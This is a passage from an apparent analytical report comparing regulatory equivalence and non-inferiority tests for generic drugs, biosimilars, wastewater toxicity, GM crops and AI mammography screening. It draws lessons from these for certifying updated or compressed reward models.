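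Companies normally compare each generic with the original brand, which prevents small differences from accumulating through a chain of copies. This doesn't guarantee that two generics match each other. One could pass with an observed ratio to the brand of 91% and another with 110%, a difference of about 21% for a patient who switches between them.

FDA published the final version of its guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* in May 2026. The notice announcing it lists changes on sample size, outlying results and drugs with unusual variability, but none to the general limits.

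### Drugs that need a different margin

With some drugs, a small change in blood level can make the treatment fail or poison the patient. For these "narrow therapeutic index" drugs, the FDA's 2022 draft ties the margin to how much the original varies from dose to dose in the same person. Let μ_T and μ_R be the average log measures for the copy and the original, and σ the original's standard deviation between doses. The company has to show that

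(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ² < θ

where θ is a constant set by the FDA. The allowed gap between the averages is therefore √θ × σ, so it shrinks when the original is very consistent. Suppose the constant allows a gap of about 10% when σ is 0.10. If σ is only 0.05, the allowed gap is about 5%. The copy must also pass the ordinary 80–125% test, and its own variability between doses must not be too much greater than the original's.

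Regulators use the same formula with a different constant to widen the margin for highly variable drugs, whose levels differ by 30% or more between doses in the same person. If σ is 0.40, the limits widen to about 70% and 143%, but the observed ratio must still be between 80% and 125%.

Setting the margin in standard deviations was a problem for paired accuracy because a candidate that disagreed more with the reference was allowed to lose more accuracy. The FDA avoids this by basing the margin only on the original drug's variability. Volunteers take the original at least twice so the study can measure how much its results vary within the same person, and a more variable copy doesn't get a wider margin. Careless measurement could still widen the margin, and the FDA tells companies to make sure that extreme values don't inflate the variability estimate.

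### After a failed study

With 80% power, one in five studies of a perfect copy will fail, so it's reasonable to let companies try again. But if a copy's true ratio is exactly at the limit and the company runs five studies, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

As a defence, the FDA requires companies, in its 2026 guidance for generics, to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, and asks for the reason behind each failure. Its 2022 draft discourages adding volunteers beyond the planned number unless the company planned for this in advance and controls the error rate. Under the draft, a company also can't exclude a volunteer's data just for looking unusual. It must have recorded a breach of the study plan at the time, and retesting the volunteer can't justify the exclusion.

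Blood levels are of little use for comparing skin creams or antacids, because these drugs act directly on the skin or in the stomach. For these products, the company may compare how well patients do on the copy, the original and a placebo. The copy and the original must pass the equivalence test, and each must also do significantly better than the placebo. Otherwise, the two products could look equivalent because neither worked in that study.

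### Heart rhythm: a margin and a positive control

The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically in each beat. Drugs that lengthen it can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) is the US edition of an international guideline on testing for this effect.

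The guideline's "thorough QT study" usually has four groups (*Cardiac Safety Investigations*, 2015). One takes the new drug at its normal dose, another takes it at a higher dose, a third takes a placebo, and the fourth takes moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval. Researchers correct each measurement for heart rate and compare the groups at matching times after the dose.

According to the criterion quoted in *Should you run a dedicated TQT study*, a drug passes if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval for its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. Researchers often check this by requiring the upper bound to be below 10 milliseconds at every time point. This is an intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of time points.

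According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, regulators start to worry at an effect of about 5 milliseconds, but the test doesn't rule out an effect that large. If a drug's true effect at one time point is 5 milliseconds and the standard error is 2 milliseconds, the drug passes at that point about 80% of the time. A pass therefore supports the claim that the average effect is below 10 milliseconds, and describing it as "no effect" overstates the result.

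Moxifloxacin is the positive control, which checks the study's assay sensitivity. According to the magazine, it should show that the study can detect a change of about 5 milliseconds.

Companies can now often avoid a separate study by modeling how the QT interval changes with the drug's concentration in the blood. A later revision of E14, quoted in Clario's *ECG evaluation in early clinical trials*, allows this if the upper bound of a two-sided 90% confidence interval for the drug's effect is below 10 milliseconds at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. The margin and the 5% error rate stay the same. If the data include concentrations far enough above that level, the company doesn't need a positive control, because a harmful effect should be larger and easier to see there.

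Failing the test doesn't automatically end a drug's development. The company has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, which is sensible because the result may only be inconclusive. The guidance is still in use, and the FDA issued revised answers to common questions about it in October 2026 (*E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation*, 2026).

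### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

Until December 2008, makers of diabetes drugs only had to show that their products lowered blood sugar (American Medical News, 2009). People with type 2 diabetes have two to four times the usual risk of heart disease, and the FDA said that no approved diabetes drug had convincingly reduced that risk. A 2007 analysis had also linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The FDA responded in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) by asking companies to rule out harm to the heart.

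The rule used the risk ratio, which is the risk of a cardiovascular event with the new drug divided by the risk without it. The FDA later restated the rule's two limits in questions to its advisers. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. To conclude that the drug caused no unacceptable increase in risk, the upper end had to be below 1.3. A company could therefore start selling a drug once it met the 1.8 limit and collect the evidence for the 1.3 limit later.

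The stricter limit needs far more data. If the drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are the same size, the number of events needed for 80% power is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln r)²

where r is the limit. This gives 91 events for a limit of 1.8 and 457 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 457 events would take about 7,600 patients followed for three years, which gives a sense of what the rule cost. The FDA advised companies to include patients at higher risk, because they have more events. It also wanted an independent committee to decide which events counted.

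The 1.8 limit was lenient. With 91 events, a drug could meet it even if its observed risk was 19% higher than the comparison group's. With 457 events, a drug could meet the 1.3 limit only if the observed increase was 8% or less.

Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018) reported that companies had completed trials of eight drugs by October 2018. None of the trials found a higher risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Companies had run the trials to rule out harm, but the same confidence intervals could also show a benefit. Some trials found a lower risk, and the FDA approved new uses for drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza as a result.

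After discussing the trials with its advisers, the agency replaced the rule in March 2020 with a draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Companies no longer had to run a separate cardiovascular trial for every new drug. The draft gave more weight to how long patients take a drug before approval and to a wider range of possible harms.

The reassuring record was a reason to reconsider the rule, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Even if the eight drugs were a random sample, eight safe results would be compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful. The rule may also have discouraged companies from developing drugs they suspected of harming the heart. A finding about ischaemic events also doesn't settle whether a drug causes heart failure. The FDA asked its advisers how far results for some drugs in a class should count for the others, which matters a great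 deal once companies stop testing each drug separately.

### Biosimilars: when the final outcome is a poor measure

A biosimilar is a near-copy of a drug made by living cells. Such drugs are too complex to copy exactly, and companies have often had to show in a trial that patients do as well on the copy as on the original. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop requiring this efficacy trial in many cases. In its draft guidance, the FDA calls laboratory comparisons generally more sensitive than these trials to differences between products, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues draft guidance with updated recommendations for assessing the need*.

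As an invented example, suppose the share of patients who respond to a drug is C/(C + K), where C is the dose and K is the dose at which half of patients respond. At a dose of 9K, 90% of patients respond to the original drug and 87.8% respond to a copy that is 20% weaker. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while a laboratory test of strength could detect the 20% loss quite easily.

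The FDA's proposal has conditions, which Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025) lists:

- Both products come from clonal cell lines, are highly purified, and can be described well by laboratory tests.
- Researchers generally understand how the original's measurable properties affect its efficacy, and the laboratory comparison can assess those properties.
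- A study comparing levels of the two products in people's blood is feasible and clinically relevant.

A company that meets these conditions would still have to run the blood-level study and check for unwanted immune reactions. It might still need an efficacy trial for a product that acts locally, since blood levels may be a poor measure of its effect, as RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study* notes.

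The condition about understanding efficacy is the important one for reward models. A measure that is easier to obtain can safely replace the final outcome only if people know how the two are related. The evidence linking accuracy to the final outcome is much stronger for best-of-n sampling than for RLHF.

Estimates of the savings from dropping efficacy trials vary widely. The law firm Goodwin cites FDA figures of $24 million on average and one to three years per trial. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* reports that dropping the trials could save up to $150 million in development costs and two to four years. The industry is split along commercial lines. Groups representing biosimilar makers want laboratory comparison to be the "new default", while PhRMA, which represents the makers of original drugs, disagrees (Eglovitch, 2026, *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy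 studies for biosimilars*).

In March 2026 the FDA went further, issuing a draft that removed its advice to run at least one direct comparison of blood levels with the US version of the original (GaBI Online, *FDA updates draft biosimilar guidance, signalling greater flexibility for developers*). The agency estimates that this could halve the cost of such studies, saving about $20 million per product (Goodwin, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development*, 2026). Comments closed on 11 May 2026. The FDA has also withdrawn its 2015 guidance on showing biosimilarity (RAPS, *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study*). European regulators are moving in the same direction. In 2025 the EMA proposed relying on laboratory and blood-level comparisons in many cases, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

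### Europe's draft guideline and the problem of lenient margins

The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace two documents of general advice from 2000 and 2005. The consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the EMA still lists the guideline as a draft. It doesn't cover bioequivalence studies of generic drugs.

The draft calls for a two-sided 95% interval for both non-inferiority and equivalence, so a false claim passes at most 2.5% of the time. The FDA's rule for generics allows 5%. For a reward model with a 2-point margin and 5% discordance, the stricter standard would raise the number of preference pairs needed for non-inferiority from 773 to about 980.

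The main criticism of non-inferiority trials is that a company can pass by choosing a generous margin. Suppose a company can afford 300 patients in each group and expects 80% of them to recover. With a 95% interval, a treatment truly as good as the existing one needs a margin of at least 9.2 percentage points to have an 80% chance of passing. The company would be tempted to declare a margin of 10 points, which could mean ten fewer recoveries in every hundred patients. With a 3-point margin, it would need about 2,800 patients per group for the same chance of passing.

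The EMA's draft rejects this practice as defining "an arbitrary achievable margin". If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a loss that matters, the company should acknowledge that it can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard. The draft also says that keeping a fixed share of the existing drug's effect is not enough to justify a margin clinically. When that effect is large, patients may not accept losing even a small share of it. The same objection applies to a rule that a reward model must keep 90% of its lead over guessing.

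The US FDA lets a company use a wider margin if the new drug has fewer side effects, but under the European EMA's draft, a company can't use expected advantages to justify a wider margin. It has to demonstrate those advantages, and regulators then weigh them against any loss of efficacy. The EMA's approach seems better for a compressed reward model, because it keeps the measured loss separate from the decision about whether the savings are worth it.

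The word "non-inferior" can mislead. The draft describes the typical aim of these trials as showing that a new drug is better than a placebo, "without necessarily being as effective as the active comparator". A drug can be non-inferior in this sense and still be worse than the drug doctors already use. Showing that any loss of effectiveness is clinically acceptable usually requires a stricter margin and a larger trial.

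Under the draft, if a trial fails to show that a drug is better than its comparator, the company can rarely turn it into a non-inferiority trial, because it probably didn't set a suitable margin beforehand. The company also shouldn't normally base its claim on the smallest margin the data would support. If the trial also tests secondary outcomes, choosing the margin this way can raise the rate of false claims, so the company has to plan for it in advance.

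## What do environmental, food and medical-software rules require?

A company that releases waste water into a river must show that the water does no serious harm, much as a generic drug maker must show that its copy matches the original. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed a non-inferiority test for this in 2010. Europe's food regulator uses an equivalence test for genetically modified crops. A Swedish trial used a non-inferiority design for AI in breast screening.

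### Waste water: toxic until shown otherwise

To test wastewater, a laboratory keeps some small animals or plants in clean water and others in wastewater diluted as it would be in the river. It then compares how well the two groups survive, grow or reproduce. This measures the combined effect of all the pollutants, including any that regulators haven't identified.

The older analysis is a detection test, whose null hypothesis is that the water isn't toxic. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) uses two hypothetical laboratories to show how the result depends on a laboratory's precision. If a discharge reduced the organisms' response by only 5%, the precise laboratory would still declare it toxic about 60% of the time. The imprecise one would miss a 20% reduction about 40% of the time.

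The Test of Significant Toxicity reverses the null hypothesis. If μ_T is the true average response in the waste water and μ_C the true average in clean water, the hypotheses are

H₀: μ_T ≤ b × μ_C (the discharge is unacceptably toxic)

H₁: μ_T > b × μ_C (any toxicity is acceptable)

EPA set b at 0.75 for chronic tests, which cover growth and reproduction as well as survival, so the discharger has to rule out a reduction of 25% or more. For acute tests, which measure only survival, b is 0.80 because EPA considers deaths more serious.

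In an invented example, ten water fleas in clean water produce an average of 20 young each, and ten in waste water produce an average of 17. The reduction is 15% in both rows of the table, but the spread in the number of young per flea differs.

| Standard deviation | Older test | Test of Significant Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 young | Toxic | Passes |
| 7 young | Passes | Toxic |

The older test penalises the careful laboratory and lets the careless one through, and the newer test does the opposite.

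### Error rates and the reward for better data

EPA set the rate of wrong passes separately for each type of test, between 5% and 25%. It chose the lowest rate in that range at which a discharge that reduces the response by 10%, which EPA considers negligible, would fail no more than 5% of the time. The table gives some of the results from EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010).

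| Test | Unacceptable reduction | Wrong passes at that reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sea urchin fertilisation | 25% | 5% |
| Mysid shrimp survival and growth | 25% | 15% |
| Water flea survival and reproduction | 25% | 20% |
| Fathead minnow survival and growth | 25% | 25% |
| Fish or water flea survival (acute) | 20% | 10% |

The noisier kinds of test therefore let more harmful discharges pass, which brings back part of the problem EPA wanted to solve. But EPA fixed the rate for each kind of test in advance, so an individual laboratory can't gain from careless work.

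A high error rate per test also matters less when there are several tests. EPA recommends at least four when a regulator decides whether a permit needs a toxicity limit, and one failure is enough to require the limit. If a discharge is exactly at the threshold and has a 25% chance of passing each test, it will pass all four independent tests about 0.4% of the time.

A developer who certifies a reward model with a single test has no such protection. At a 2-point margin and 5% discordance, allowing a 25% false-pass rate would reduce the preference pairs needed from 773 to about 290, but one in four models that had lost exactly 2 points would be certified.

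Dischargers whose water is acceptable can improve their chances of passing by using more replicates, which are separate containers of organisms given the same treatment. EPA simulated acute tests on water fleas with fairly noisy data and a 10% rate of wrong passes. When the true reduction was 10%, which is acceptable, the discharge failed 12% of the time with four replicates and 4% with six. When the true reduction was 20%, which is not acceptable, it failed 90% of the time with either number. Under the older test, extra replicates would have made both discharges more likely to fail.

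The laboratories must also show that their tests can detect harm. They regularly expose the organisms to a known poison, and the red abalone test is valid only if 56 micrograms of zinc per litre has a significant effect. In the water flea reproduction test, the clean-water group must have at least 80% survival and an average of 15 young per surviving female. Reward model developers could similarly check that their test detects deliberately damaged copies of the model, and require a minimum accuracy from the reference model.

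### How the two water tests compare

EPA applied both tests to water-flea data for 409 water samples from a California monitoring programme. The tests agreed on 92% of the samples. Of the rest, 24 were toxic only under the newer test, all with observed reductions above 25%, and 7 were toxic only under the older test, with reductions below 15%. The 24 samples generally had noisier data than the 7.

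EPA concludes that its newer test gives better protection while passing more of the acceptable samples. The comparison supports this only in part, because nobody knew the samples' true toxicity, and some of the 24 may have been harmless water with an unlucky result. The newer test also isn't always stricter. For some organisms, when the data are precise, it passes more discharges with a true reduction of 25% than the older test does, because it allows so many wrong passes at that reduction.

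Moore and Moore (2013) object that presuming toxicity raises the risk of false failures, especially when organisms vary a lot. They are right that noisy data can now put a discharger in breach of its permit even when its discharge is not toxic. But the discharger can reduce that risk by paying for more replicates, while people downstream can do nothing about a toxic discharge that passes because of noisy data.

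### Who may redefine "toxic"?

EPA published the test as non-binding guidance. NACWA, an association of clean-water agencies, says in *Amended Complaint Filed in California Whole Effluent Toxicity Litigation* (2017) that EPA pressed states to adopt the test without the required rulemaking. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that dischargers couldn't challenge the guidance itself, only its use in individual permits, according to Taft's *Ninth Circuit Rules That EPA's 2010 WET Testing Methodology Is Not Subject*.

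California's State Water Resources Control Board had meanwhile adopted the test in its *State Policy for Water Quality Control* (2020). Dischargers sued, and in August 2025 the California Court of Appeal ruled in *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025) that the state could not use the test for federal discharge permits.

The court's main reason was that toxicity is defined only by the method used to measure it. Federal rules approve two measures for chronic tests, the highest concentration with no observed effect and the concentration that reduces the response by 25%. The court found that the new test uses neither. It cited EPA's own figures for discharges that reduced the response by 10–15%, of which the older test classified 98% as toxic and the new test classified none. The court added that if the threshold were only a statistical detail, a regulator could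 just as well set it at 99%.

The judges thought the new test was probably more effective and fairer to dischargers, but held that California could not change the definition of toxicity in this way. Another division of the same court had reached the opposite conclusion in an unpublished opinion in December 2024. The California Supreme Court agreed in November 2025 to review whether the test violates federal rules, according to the law firm GMSR's case summary, *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025).

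A developer who replaces a detection test with a non-inferiority test changes the meaning of "degraded", because a model with a proven loss can now pass if the loss is smaller than the margin. If the developer has promised customers "no degradation", the customers need to know about the change and the margin.

### Genetically modified crops: two tests and a natural margin

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compares a genetically modified crop with a similar conventional one on characteristics such as nutrients, height and yield. Researchers used to rely on a test of difference, which will find many differences if there is enough field data. Most of these may not matter, because ordinary varieties of maize or soybean also differ from one another.

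EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) proposed including commercial varieties in the field trials to measure natural variation. According to Van Der Voet and Paoletti, in *Equivalence Testing Approaches in Genetically Modified Organism Risk Assessment*, EFSA has combined two tests since 2011. The first tests whether the modified crop differs from its conventional counterpart, and the second tests whether it is equivalent to a reference group of commercial varieties that people have eaten safely. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (2011) derives the equivalence limits from the reference varieties and recommends showing both results on one graph.

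In a simplified example with invented numbers, commercial maize varieties contain an average of 10 grams of protein per 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between varieties. Limits set two standard deviations either side of the average are 8.4 and 11.6. The conventional counterpart has 10.2 grams and the modified maize has 9.6, with a 90% interval from 9.3 to 9.9. The modified maize differs significantly from its counterpart, but its whole interval is within the limits, so it is equivalent to the commercial varieties.

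Some plant scientists argue that the equivalence test is enough, since most of the significant differences are within the limits. Keeping the difference test as well still seems useful, because a difference from the counterpart can show that the modification had an unintended effect, even a harmless one.

Regulators also have to interpret dozens of results for each crop. EFSA's *Public Consultation on the statistical considerations for GMOs safety* (2009) suggests comparing the share of significant differences with the share expected between two randomly chosen commercial varieties. A larger share is a reason for concern, as is a cluster of differences in related characteristics.

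### A margin from accepted reward models

A developer could set a margin for a reward model in the same way. Suppose eight reward models have worked well in the same product, and their accuracies on 5,000 preference pairs are 78%, 79%, 79%, 80%, 80%, 81%, 81% and 82%. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is 1.3 points, so a lower limit set two standard deviations below the average would be 77.4%.

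The developer compresses the best of the eight, and its accuracy falls from 82% to 79%. The lower end of the 90% interval for the new accuracy is about 78.1%, so the compressed model is within the accepted range. However, it would fail a non-inferiority test against the original with a 2-point margin, because it has lost 3 points.

Whether this loss matters depends on why the developer accepted the other models. If they have a record of good service, that is some evidence that the variation among them is harmless, which noise between reruns does not provide. This is the main attraction of EFSA's approach. But a protein level of 9.6 grams can be as good as one of 10.2, while higher accuracy is normally better, and users of the 82% model may have come to depend on its accuracy.

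The record used to set the margin also has to come from the same use of the reward model. Nine of Malik and colleagues' reward models produced almost equally good policies when used for training, although their accuracy varied by 19 points. A 19-point margin would be far too wide for best-of-n sampling.

Eight models also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.9 to 2.7 points, so the lower limit could reasonably be anywhere from 74.7% to 78.3%. Many reward models share a base model or training data, which makes the estimate even less reliable. A developer could also widen the margin by adding a poor reward model to the list, so an outsider should approve the list before the test.

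Finally, a fault that accepted models share counts as normal under this method. Translation disturbed most of the reward models that Zang and colleagues audited, so a new model with the same weakness would fall well within the usual range. Natural variation can help set a margin for average accuracy, but a safety limit needs to be based on the harm that errors would do.

### Breast screening: a trial of the final outcome

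In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which AI decided whether each examination needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial, which recruited from April 2021 to December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

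The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%, so researchers had to show that the AI arrangement raised the rate by less than that, if at all. At the standard group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the trial met its non-inferiority criterion. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. A rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to just under 1.2. This is good evidence against a rise of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI lowers the rate.

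The trial passed only because the AI group did better than the standard group. With so few interval cancers, a method exactly as good as double reading would have had only about a 24% chance of passing on a 95% interval. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 270,000 women in each group. Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty for a reward model's safety test.

Screening with AI also found more of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without AI, while specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The equal specificity matters because a system can easily find more cancers by raising more false alarms. Similarly, a reward model that gives low scores to every risky-looking answer will reject more dangerous answers, so its developer should also test how often it rejects harmless ones.

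The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the radiologists, so it can't support replacing them altogether. Similarly, a reward model's good results in a pipeline with human review don't show that it works without review. The results on interval cancers took until January 2026, more than three years after recruitment ended. A company may want to update its software many times in that time, and it can't repeat such a trial for every update.

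### Change control plans for medical AI

The FDA lets companies plan some updates to AI-enabled medical devices in advance. Its non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the method. A company submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

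A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists:

- The changes the company intends to make.
- The methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them.
- An assessment of their impact.

A non-inferiority test would fit in the second part. The company could name the test data, the reference version and the margin before training the update, so that it can't choose them to suit the result. Even with an authorised plan, the evidence that a later update works has to come from the tests the company runs each time, and planning a weak test in advance does not make it stronger.

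Because Feng and colleagues found creep in their simulations, a plan should require comparisons with the original version and with any better version the company has approved since.

For a reward model, a plan of this kind could cover compression to 8 or 4 bits and monthly retraining on new preference labels. It would set a margin for overall accuracy and a stricter one for safety, and specify who supplies fresh test pairs. If an update failed, the developer would keep the old version. A new base model should fall outside the plan, because a change of lineage requires full training experiments.

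### Do general AI rules call for such a test?

None of these regulators wrote its rules for reward models. The FDA's plans could affect a reward model indirectly if a company used it to retrain the model in a medical device.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more widely. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy, and a substantial modification can require a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach. But the Act as adopted doesn't prescribe a non-inferiority test or a margin for an updated model, or set separate requirements for reward models.

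Some rules in late 2026 may still call for non-inferiority evidence, because amendments, technical standards and developers' own safety frameworks can all add to the Act's requirements. A developer who claims to comply with one of these should check whether the current text specifies a margin, a reference version and a rule for inconclusive results. A general duty to evaluate each new model doesn't specify them, because a developer could satisfy it with a detection test on 50 preference pairs.

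### Outcomes, reviewers and populations

Developers can adopt the reversed burden of proof and the advance plan even if no law requires them. Other features of these rules depend on conditions that reward models often lack.

The first is an agreed outcome. The Swedish researchers counted cancers, and EPA's laboratories count surviving fish and young water fleas. People may agree on what to count and still dispute the margin, as in the California lawsuit. Human judges often disagree about which of two responses is better, and in RLHF even a reliable measure of a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to the policy that results. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, come closest to providing an agreed outcome, but they cover only part of what a reward model does.

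An outside evaluator is easier to arrange. EPA chose the thresholds and error rates for its test, and California requires dischargers to report the size of the effect as well as whether they passed. The developer of a reward model, by contrast, usually chooses the test pairs, labels and margin, and decides what to publish. An outside evaluator could approve the margin, keep the test pairs secret and publish the result whether or not the model passed.

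A stable population is the hardest condition to meet. Dischargers have to test waste water regularly because it varies, and developers should likewise retest a reward model during RLHF. But RLHF also pushes the policy towards the bad responses that its reward model overrates, whereas nothing pushes waste water towards the pollutants that water fleas happen to tolerate. Developers should therefore schedule retests by how much the policy has changed, rather than at fixed time intervals.
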